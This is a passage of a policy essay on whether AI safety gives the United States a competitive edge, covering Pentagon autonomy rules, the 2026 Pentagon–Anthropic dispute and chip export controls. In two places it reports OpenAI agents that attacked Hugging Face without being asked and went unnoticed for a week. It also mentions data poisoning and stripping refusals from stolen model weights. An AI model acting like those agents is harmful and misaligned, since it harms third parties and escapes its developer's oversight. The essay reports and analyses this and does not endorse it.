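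Adversaries will also try to cause failures. Flournoy warned that they could trick a targeting tool into choosing a civilian vehicle, or corrupt a weapon's data until it shut down. Lospinoso had told the Senate Armed Services Committee about a similar weakness in civilian products, in which a few dots on a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it as a green light.

The Pentagon had already put this reasoning into its rules. In January 2023 it revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve each shot.

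The directive requires testers to check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The DARPA robot that Marines somersaulted past would have failed such a test. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The revision also incorporated the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which people must be able to audit a system's methods and switch it off if it acts in unintended ways.

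More testing does not always make a military stronger, because a mediocre drone that arrives during a war may be more useful than an excellent one that arrives after it. Sankar told the senators in April that Ukrainian forces were adopting new AI in days, while the American government could take years. He wanted soldiers to get systems as early as possible and improve them through use.

The value of reliability also depends on how a system fails. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of small, cheap and expendable autonomous systems within two years. The military can buy replacements if one drone in ten falls into the sea, but it can't use the drones if one in ten attacks the wrong ship.

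Hicks later put the point more cautiously. In a keynote the following February, she said that the Pentagon needed both speed and safety and did not have "the luxury of choosing one or the other", Inside Defense reported. The Pentagon could need both even if they compete for the same engineers and time.

### Trusted systems are adopted faster

Sankar told the Senate Armed Services Committee that everyone believed AI was valuable, but that it was "not viable without trust". He said users had to understand the data behind a model and why it sometimes behaved unexpectedly. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) later applied the argument to the military, saying that people work around systems they distrust and that a technology nobody uses brings no advantage.

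Michael Horowitz had studied the wider problem before he joined the Pentagon. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, Gregory Allen asks him about "adoption capacity", a concept from Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. It means a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics into practice. Two countries with the same inventions can gain very different amounts from them, as Britain and the United States did with carrier aviation.

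One accident might undo years of AI adoption. Matheny warned that a major AI accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Flournoy expected that after an AI system's first disastrous decision on the battlefield, soldiers would stop trusting AI and lawmakers would probably suspend or ban its use.

Matheny also said that safety had helped early American aviation, cars and drugs. In his account, government standards and testing made the products safer, which earned consumers' trust and then market leadership. Aviation is his best example, because the industry asked for the federal licensing that Congress introduced in 1926. Drugs fit his account only partly, because Congress did not require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. Cars are a poor example, since American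 manufacturers had led the world for decades before Congress ordered federal safety standards in 1966, and much of the industry resisted them.

People also adopt systems that are not very reliable, because convenience and the fear of falling behind can be enough to persuade them. ChatGPT spread extremely quickly, although Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that it tended to produce false or misleading answers (Klare and Rostampour, 2023, *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*). The advantage therefore goes to developers who seem trustworthy, which can be easier than being trustworthy unless outsiders can check. Outsiders often can't check military systems, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has complained that even basic information about whether the Pentagon's AI systems are effective and safe is often hidden from Congress and the public.

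### Guardrails win allies

Matheny told the senators in April that being a "beacon for safety" would win allies, and that the United States could be the first to adopt some of the necessary guardrails. If other countries then copied the American rules, American companies would already comply with them, and foreign competitors would have to change their products. In his June testimony, Matheny proposed a practical step in this direction by asking Congress to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology enough money to take a full part in writing international AI standards.

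Hicks made a similar argument about the military. In November 2023 she said that an approach based on American values would ensure that the country "continues to come out ahead". By March 2024 she was citing those values as a reason for the existing lead over China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024). Her claim is hard to test, and American advantages in chips and research explain much of the lead without any appeal to values.

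The best evidence that safety is a competitive advantage is a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023. Josh Wallin, a fellow at CNAS (2023), described the declaration and an op-ed by Hicks as part of a government-wide push for international norms. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, so a public American commitment did attract partners. But the declaration is not legally binding, many of the endorsers were already American allies, and China did not endorse it. That October, Hicks said American values "set us apart from our strategic competitors", as Joint Base San Antonio reported. Those values may lead allies to prefer the United States, but they do not change what China builds.

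Flournoy cited a broader agreement, a statement on the ethics of AI that 193 countries approved in November 2021. The United States was not among them because at the end of 2018 it had left UNESCO, the UN agency responsible for the statement. Other governments were evidently willing to write principles without American guidance. This is a reason for the United States to take part, but it also suggests that Matheny overstated how much other countries were waiting for a leader. The developing countries that Drexel described in 2025 were suspicious of safety rules in general.

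### Secure laboratories are harder to steal from

A rival that can't copy a model has to build its own, which takes longer. In June, Matheny extended his proposal for security requirements in Pentagon contracts to all federal contracts with AI developers. He also wanted cloud-computing companies to check who their customers were before letting them train such a model.

Lospinoso told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the builders of the internet had concentrated on what it could do and thought about security afterward, and that the country was now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on cybersecurity as a result. He wanted AI developers to protect their systems before deploying them widely, including against "data poisoning", in which an attacker alters the data a model learns from.

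Flournoy wrote that Chinese policy encouraged hackers, officials and employees to steal Western intellectual property. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files concerned the chips and software that Google used to train large models. They would have helped a competitor build its own models, though they did not include Google's.

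The interests of the company, the country and the rest of the world overlap more on security than on any other kind of safety. But strict access controls slow researchers down, and a company that guards a model's weights gives up the benefits of publishing them. Matheny accepted that loss, and in April he called for rules to stop companies from freely sharing their most capable models.

### A model that answers every question

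Not all of these claims apply to catastrophic risk. A model that answers every question accurately would also explain how to make a dangerous pathogen if asked.

A model that answers a user's questions about pathogens is perfectly reliable, because it does what the user intends. Making it more accurate would only make it more dangerous, and the user would regard a refusal as a malfunction. Hicks was right that unsafe weapons are often ineffective, but effective systems are not necessarily safe. The competitive advantage of reliability therefore gives nobody a reason to fix this model.

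The need for customers' trust gives developers a little more incentive to prevent catastrophic misuse. A hospital or an army might reject a model if it knew that the model was helping terrorists. But most customers never ask about pathogens, and they get good answers to their own questions, so they would probably keep trusting the model until someone used it in an attack. Somebody therefore has to look for the danger beforehand. Matheny wanted developers to assess risks before training a model, and to conduct safety evaluations and red teaming before releasing it.

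Guardrails can deal with the problem directly, because a government can forbid models to give certain answers, whatever the user wants. If allied governments required every model to pass a test showing that it would not help users make biological weapons, a company whose model already passed would have an advantage. This works only if those governments care about catastrophic misuse. A country mainly worried about privacy or discrimination will not reward a company because its model refuses to explain how to make a virus.

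The claim about security is the strongest, because preventing theft matters more as models become more dangerous. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the refusals the developer added. But security doesn't stop a customer from asking the public version for dangerous information.

Reliability and trust, which defense officials talked about most, thus protect mainly against accidents, while guardrails and security also protect against misuse. Loss of control is harder to classify. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreliable, since they did something their developer had not asked for, and no army would want them. But OpenAI took a week to discover what they had done. The demand for reliable systems protects people only from failures that someone can detect in time. Matheny wanted research on building AI agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all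 situations", which nobody knew how to do.

### If safety pays, why require it?

Matheny said that many AI firms were asking for government oversight because "It's good for business". An economist might object that if safety earned companies more than it cost, they should have supplied it without government prompting. Otherwise, a rule might be necessary, but safety would then be a burden on them.

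The objection is strongest for catastrophes, because most of the harm falls on people who are neither the company's owners nor its customers. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk for the world as a whole. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would spend no more than that if it cared only about profit. The numbers are invented, but for any accident large enough to bankrupt the company, the gap between the total damage and the company's loss widens as the damage grows. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will also spend too little, though the shortfall is smaller.

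One reply is that buyers often can't judge safety until something goes wrong. They have no reason to pay more for a safe product if they can't tell it from an unsafe one, so the company that invests in safety loses money. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market. Government testing can help by showing buyers which products are safer, and this is probably the best way to read Matheny's testimony that public standards and testing came first and trust followed.

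An accident at one company can also hurt the rest of its industry. American utilities voluntarily set up an institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants because an accident at any plant would have threatened them all, but they did so only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Another reply is that managers think too much about the near future. In Lospinoso's account of the internet, companies put off security that would have been cheaper to build in from the start. Competition makes this short-term thinking worse, because a developer that expects rivals to overtake it within six months gains little from a reputation that takes years to earn.

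The government can also pay for safety as a customer. Sankar told the senators that the government had bought 95 percent of all integrated circuits in the late 1960s, and that the country should aspire to something similar with AI. Flournoy suggested that the Pentagon require its AI suppliers to meet strict standards for data protection and cybersecurity, which could make AI safer "not just for the armed forces, but for everyone". Companies often prefer to maintain one version of a product, so one customer's requirements can shape what everyone else buys, but only if that customer is large. Histories of the chip industry place Sankar's figure in the early 1960s, and by the end of the decade commercial buyers were buying most of the chips. AI companies already had a huge civilian market in 2023.

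These are good reasons to think that companies neglect some safety measures that would benefit them, and that regulation could strengthen American industry. But they do not apply to the other $99 billion of expected damage in the example, which the company would never have to pay for. To justify protecting against that damage, officials have to argue that it is worth a real sacrifice. Flournoy came close to this argument when she wrote that the stakes of slowing AI down and of racing ahead without precautions were both unacceptably high, and that heavy regulation might drive the best innovators abroad. Her view is closer to the "dueling risks" of Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin than to Matheny's idea of safety as a differentiator.

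### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance, who as a senator had favored caution in March 2023, rejected the premise as vice president. On February 11, 2025, he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

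Vance also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This offers another explanation for the behavior Matheny had noticed, because oversight can help a company whose smaller competitors can't afford to comply. That may be a reason to write the rules carefully, but it does not show that the dangers are imaginary.

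About 60 countries, including China, then signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Anyone who agreed with Matheny about the beacon could see this as a missed opportunity to lead. But the British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did not do enough on national security, so refusing to sign was not necessarily a rejection of safety.

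Vance kept part of the 2023 argument. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He wanted American AI to be the world's "gold standard" and the United States to be other countries' partner of choice, which was also Matheny's aim. He warned foreign governments that cheap technology from authoritarian countries could give those countries access to the buyers' information systems, so he evidently thought trust helps sell AI. But he disagreed with Matheny about whether safety rules were the way to earn that trust.

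Neither of them had much evidence on that point. But the change of policy weakened the claim about allies, because governments that had looked to Washington for guidance now had reason to doubt that American guardrails would outlast an election.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought over whether the company's safety limits made its AI more or less useful to the military. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

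Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to describe the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

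Hegseth could have let the contract end through the usual procurement process, but, as the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment explains, his department invoked a rarely used law on supply-chain security. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these measures and calls the government's record supporting them "slim".

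Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

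Both sides appealed to reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A weapon that attacks the wrong people or stops in the middle of a lawful mission does not do what its users intend. Hicks's remark about unsafe systems can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which failure was more likely and who should decide.

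According to Reuters, Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Its limit on surveillance therefore did not depend on reliability, since a more accurate system would violate those rights more effectively. As with the pathogen question, the danger came from the user's aims.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. That condition would not have ruled out autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them. The Pentagon can also amend its own directive or waive a review, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. However, military leaders, unlike a private supplier, answer to elected officials for how they fight. The dispute was partly about who should decide how the military uses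 Claude, which none of the four claims covers.

Sankar had been right that distrust stops adoption, but the Pentagon distrusted a supplier's power to enforce its safety limits. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Flournoy had also worried about black boxes in 2023, but she saw them as a reason for more testing and oversight. Whether safety limits earn a company the trust it needs depends on its customers, since limits that reassure the public can alarm the military.

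The dispute also revealed a risk in relying on the government as a buyer. Flournoy had wanted the Pentagon to use its purchasing power to make suppliers more careful about data protection and cybersecurity. In 2026 the Pentagon used that power to press Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its Pentagon contract. The prospect of such a loss gives other suppliers a strong incentive to accept the government's terms. The loss is weaker evidence that safety is bad for business in general, because Anthropic attributes it to a government penalty and not to customers who wanted a less cautious product.

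Supporters of the Pentagon thought the limits helped China. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes the department's belief that it needed the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. A Fox News opinion article argued that no executives in Beijing were refusing the military access. At the April 2023 hearing, Senator Schmitt had similarly criticized Google for leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, while doing AI research in China.

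Excluding a leading American developer also weakens the military if access to the best models matters as much as the Pentagon believed. The armed forces were using AI heavily at the time. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that they struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits weakened American forces. Lin ruled on retaliation, and the majority in Washington held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant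 the request. A reversal would limit the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier in this way, but the judges could still avoid deciding whether the military is better off without the limits.

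## Export controls as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China on October 7, 2022, officials described the measure as a defense against the Chinese military. Over the next year, researchers at RAND and CNAS began to treat chip controls as a way to prevent AI catastrophes too. The idea appealed to people who held both concerns, because keeping chips from Chinese laboratories would make it harder for China to overtake the United States and less likely that those laboratories would cause an accident. But preventing catastrophes this way required much more than a ban on sales to one country, and some of the additional measures would have applied to American companies.

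### How controlling chips could make AI safer

Very few companies can supply the chips that a frontier model needs. In 2023 Nvidia designed most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured them, and TSMC relied on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms, which governments have little hope of stopping at a border. Governments can stop a shipment of chips, count the chips in a building and ask who paid for them.

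Withholding chips delays a rival. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model using *R* times as much compute as the best-equipped Chinese laboratory has. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the compute needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of *a* each year, while the Chinese laboratory's supply grows by a factor of *g*. The Chinese laboratory can match the model after ln *R* / ln(*ag*) years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *a* roughly 3.

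| American advantage in compute (*R*) | Yearly growth of Chinese compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | none | 25 months |
| 10 times | doubles | 15 months |
| 3 times | none | 12 months |
| 3 times | doubles | 7 months |

The values of *R* and the growth rates are invented, and the formula assumes that Chinese researchers learn every new method immediately. But it shows why leaks matter, since the delay falls by about half if smuggling or licensed sales cut the American advantage from ten times to three.

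A delay reduces the risk of catastrophe only if somebody uses it. American laboratories could use the time to proceed more cautiously, which is what Amodei had in mind when he said export controls might create a safety margin. Governments could also use it to prepare defenses against new weapons.

Chip controls can also help a government identify who is able to train a frontier model. Matheny's complaint that AI lacks the usual intelligence signatures applies to software, but a cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to detect because it requires a seller, a building and a great deal of electricity. Officials who know where the large clusters are can watch a small number of sites, even if they can't tell what a particular model is for.

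Finally, a government that licenses a scarce product can attach conditions to the license. It might require the buyer to guard the chips, admit inspectors or accept hardware that the seller can slow down remotely. This would turn a ban into regulation, and the same reasoning applies to domestic buyers.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, explained to senators on September 19, 2023, why oversight should begin with hardware. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), he describes three stages in a model's life: a large concentration of chips, a training run costing millions of dollars or more, and release. If the developer publishes the whole model online, Alstott said, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". The chips are the earliest point at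 which a government can intervene, and the easiest to find.

### The chip rules and their stated purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, required a license under its 2022 rule for chips that were very fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that must constantly share results. But Nvidia could easily comply by cutting the connection speed of its A100 chip from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. It renamed the slower chip the A800 and sold it to China legally. It similarly modified its newer H100 to make the H800 for China.

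The revised rule of October 17, 2023, closed this gap by dropping connection speed as a criterion. It used total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license, and a second test covered smaller chips with high performance for their size. The A800 scored about 5,000 and the H800 almost 16,000. The rule also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere whose parent company was Chinese.

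Officials justified both rules mainly by citing China's military modernization. In 2022 the bureau said that China used such chips to develop advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A year later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the focus was still on military applications. Safety was a minor part of the 2023 rule, in which the bureau asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities.

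Denying chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory serves both military and safety goals, but the two goals call for different uses of the resulting lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to keep as large a lead as possible. An official with that aim has no reason to let American laboratories give up part of the lead to proceed more cautiously, whereas someone who wants to prevent catastrophes would consider the lead partly wasted if none of it were used that way.

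Limiting China's military modernization and preventing an AI catastrophe also require rules that cover different actors. To limit modernization, regulators need to know whether a buyer is connected to the Chinese armed forces. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe have to cover a careless company in California and a terrorist group renting computers under a false name, neither of which appears in the justification for the chip rules.

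### Matheny's package

Matheny's proposals became much more specific between March and April 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, on March 8, Matheny (2023) asked senators to treat the computers used for AI as critical infrastructure "that can be stolen or subverted". He therefore recommended that the government consider requirements to track where the hardware went and what people used it for. This was one of eight recommendations, and he did not explain how the tracking would work.

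GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared over the next two weeks. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on April 19, Matheny grouped together a set of measures aimed at keeping advanced AI away from "bad actors".

- *Export controls with exceptions.* The government would keep strong controls on leading chips and chipmaking tools but license harmless uses of chips that it could have slowed down remotely if necessary.
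- *Reporting.* Companies would have to tell the government about large clusters of chips, large training runs and large finished models. Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry.
- *Customer checks.* Pentagon contracts would require cloud-computing companies to find out who their customers were before letting them train a large model, as banks do before opening an account. Contracts with AI developers would require similar checks.
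- *Protection against theft.* The same contracts would set strong cybersecurity requirements for developers.

For the longer term, Matheny wanted research on controls inside the chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

Only the export controls in Matheny's package were aimed at foreign countries. Most of the package would have applied to American cloud companies and AI developers, because they had most of the chips. This is the main difference between his approach and the idea that Washington could make the world safer just by holding China back.

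#### Where to set the thresholds

Matheny proposed reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters. In September, Alstott suggested a cluster threshold of 10,000 chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the thresholds at 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

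Matheny's threshold for training runs may be slightly lower than Biden's, even though its number is ten times as high, because it is measured in bit operations. Developers in 2023 usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. If one operation on such numbers counts as 16 bit operations, as in the chip rules' formula, Matheny's 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, compared with Biden's 10^26. Both thresholds were meant for the next generation of models, and neither would have covered GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

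The thresholds for clusters differed far more. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at peak, and developers typically get around 40 percent of that during training. On those assumptions, the smallest reportable clusters would take very different amounts of time to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Proposal | Smallest cluster to report | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
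|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 1,000 chips | about 8 years |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10,000 chips | about 290 days |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s | about 29 days |

Under Matheny's threshold, the government would have collected reports on many clusters too small to train a frontier model, including some at universities. It would also have had years of warning as a developer added chips. The order's threshold exempted nearly everyone from reporting, but a company that had just crossed it could finish training a reportable model within a month.

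Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 was trained with roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute in the order's threshold, yet it performed almost as well as the best American models. With 671 billion parameters, R1 would have exceeded Matheny's limit on model size, but so would WuDao 2.0, which impressed people mostly by its parameter count. Regulators therefore have to test models to find the dangerous ones, and can use compute only to decide which to test first.

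### What the government adopted by early 2024

Executive Order 14110 contained much of what Matheny had asked for. As he had suggested, it used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies training or planning to train a model above the threshold. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red teaming. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, because officials feared that a fairly small specialized model could help someone design a pathogen. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

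That December, Politico reported that RAND researchers, including Alstott, had played a large part in preparing the order. This would explain the resemblance, though by then Matheny's ideas were common among other AI policy specialists.

| Proposal | What existed by early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Track computing hardware | Owners of very large clusters report where they are; no register of individual chips |
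| License chips that can be throttled remotely | A request for public comment on technical limits |
| Report large training runs | Required above 10^26 operations |
| Check cloud customers | A draft rule covering foreign customers |
| Protect models against theft | Developers describe their security; no minimum standard |

In January 2024, the Commerce Department published its draft rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Matheny had wanted checks on all customers, but the draft would not have covered an American extremist renting chips in the United States. The department had not completed the rule when Biden left office a year later.

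The executive order was weakest on protection against theft. In July 2023 leading AI companies had promised the White House to invest in protecting their unreleased models, and the order required them to report what they were doing. A company with poor security could comply by reporting it. Alstott had recommended going further and requiring anyone building a model several times larger than existing ones to maintain security during and after training. The requirement would cover the people who handled the hardware as well as the code.

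Alstott also wanted independent assessments before, during and after training, and a government body with the power to stop an unsafe model. He compared this body to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves a rocket launch only if the rocket points away from people's houses. The order required companies to share their own test results but gave no agency the power to stop an unsafe model.

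President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but the chip rules remained. Congress had enacted neither, so the chip rules probably survived because restricting China had more support than supervising American developers.

### Smugglers and 300 officials

Gregory Allen of CSIS testified beside Alstott in September 2023 and called the 2022 chip controls one of the two most important foreign-policy decisions of that year, along with the response to the war in Ukraine. He was much less impressed with their enforcement. The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC alone had reportedly employed 800 people full-time for more than two years to find alternatives to American technology. Allen told the subcommittee that the entire American export-control agency had 300 people and that its budget was about to fall after inflation.

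The following month, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. They found that smuggling was already happening on a limited scale and expected it to grow as China's legal options narrowed. They recommended a register of chip owners, inspections to check that the chips were still where their owners said, and more money for the bureau. With a register, an inspector could pick chips at random and ask the registered owners to produce them, so a smuggler would have to find an owner willing to risk being caught.

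In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because the US government did not know where exported chips were. Matheny had proposed in March 2023 that it keep track of them.

Smuggling weakens the safety argument for export controls more than the military one. The Chinese army gains only the computing power of the smuggled chips. But a government that tracks chips to learn who can train a frontier model also loses sight of some of the places it needs to watch, because buyers of smuggled chips have every reason to hide them. A total ban with weak enforcement could leave Washington knowing less about Chinese laboratories than licensed sales with inspections would. This is the best argument for Matheny's exception for chips whose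 use can be limited remotely.

It was unclear whether such chips were practical. Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the September hearing, wanted AI hardware eventually to run only systems that were safe by design. Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, answered that there was "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented" and that it would take basic research. A chip performs arithmetic, and there is no simple way to build one that detects whether a calculation concerns a weather forecast or a virus.

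Slowing a chip down or checking its location is easier than judging what it computes. In January 2024, CNAS argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* that many AI chips already had some of the necessary security features. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks. Days later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chips it sold in China contained back doors, and the company replied that its products had no kill switches and never should have them. China might therefore refuse to buy chips with the features that would make them safe to sell there.

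### Objections to the controls

Export controls may have soured relations with China and made agreement on AI safety less likely, but relations on this subject were already poor and had produced no agreement. The Chinese government regarded the 2022 rule as an attempt to hold back its economy, and had some reason to, since many of the affected chips went to ordinary companies. But Allen testified that while he worked at the Pentagon, before the rule, it had repeatedly asked the Chinese military for talks on the risks of military AI, and the Chinese had refused every time.

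The objection that export controls push China to build its own chips is partly true. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to buy from Huawei instead, which gave Huawei money and feedback that help a manufacturer improve. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for years, and that 800 YMTC employees were already looking for substitutes in 2021. The rules also covered chipmaking equipment, which is harder to replace than a chip design. Allen and Hassan agreed that these restrictions depended on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sold similar machines and whose governments adopted their own limits in 2023.

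Both sides can be right, over different periods. Controls can slow China for some years while its factories catch up, then lose their effect once it has a complete supply chain. At that point, exporters also could not set conditions on how China uses chips. As a way to reduce catastrophic risk, controls make the most sense if the dangerous period comes soon.

*Export controls do nothing about American models.* Keeping chips out of China can't prevent an American laboratory from causing an accident, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran on chips their owner was entitled to use. Matheny and Alstott would have agreed, which is why they proposed domestic reporting. The objection counts against relying on export controls alone, which the United States came close to doing after January 2025.

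Export controls may make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when every team's capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Export controls lengthen the lead, but they can also increase enmity. For example, if they raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to about 0.71 despite the longer lead. Controls help in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

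Controls could also create the now-or-never pressure that Mulder described. Some critics worry especially about Taiwan, because China would lose less from a war that stopped production of TSMC's best chips if it could no longer buy them. Supporters of the controls reply that China would still suffer enormously from such a war and that it claimed Taiwan long before there were export controls on AI chips. Both points are fair, and they weaken the objection but don't eliminate it.

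The falling cost of computing creates a different problem. Allen told the subcommittee it was good that nuclear weapons were expensive and complicated, but said many other dangerous technologies were losing this protection. He noted that even at the usual pace of improvement in chips, computers would be about 1,000 times better after 20 years. A training run that only a rich company could afford in 2023 would eventually be affordable for a small company that no chip rule would cover. Export controls can only postpone this, so the case for them again depends on what people do in the meantime.

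### Did the controls slow China?

DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the revised rule of October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that the first rule had a large gap, and that good engineers can do a lot with moderately restricted chips. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded many people that the controls had failed, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the tighter rule, because laboratories keep using chips for years after buying them.

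Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. Liang had no obvious motive to exaggerate the effect of an American policy. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems.

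Production figures support the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. If so, the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, by CNAS's middle estimate, were not far short of a year's output from China's leading manufacturer. Kessler was defending a policy he administered, though he also warned that China was catching up quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. But Nvidia was losing sales, and its falling share shows only that Chinese companies were buying from other suppliers, not that they had as much compute as they wanted.

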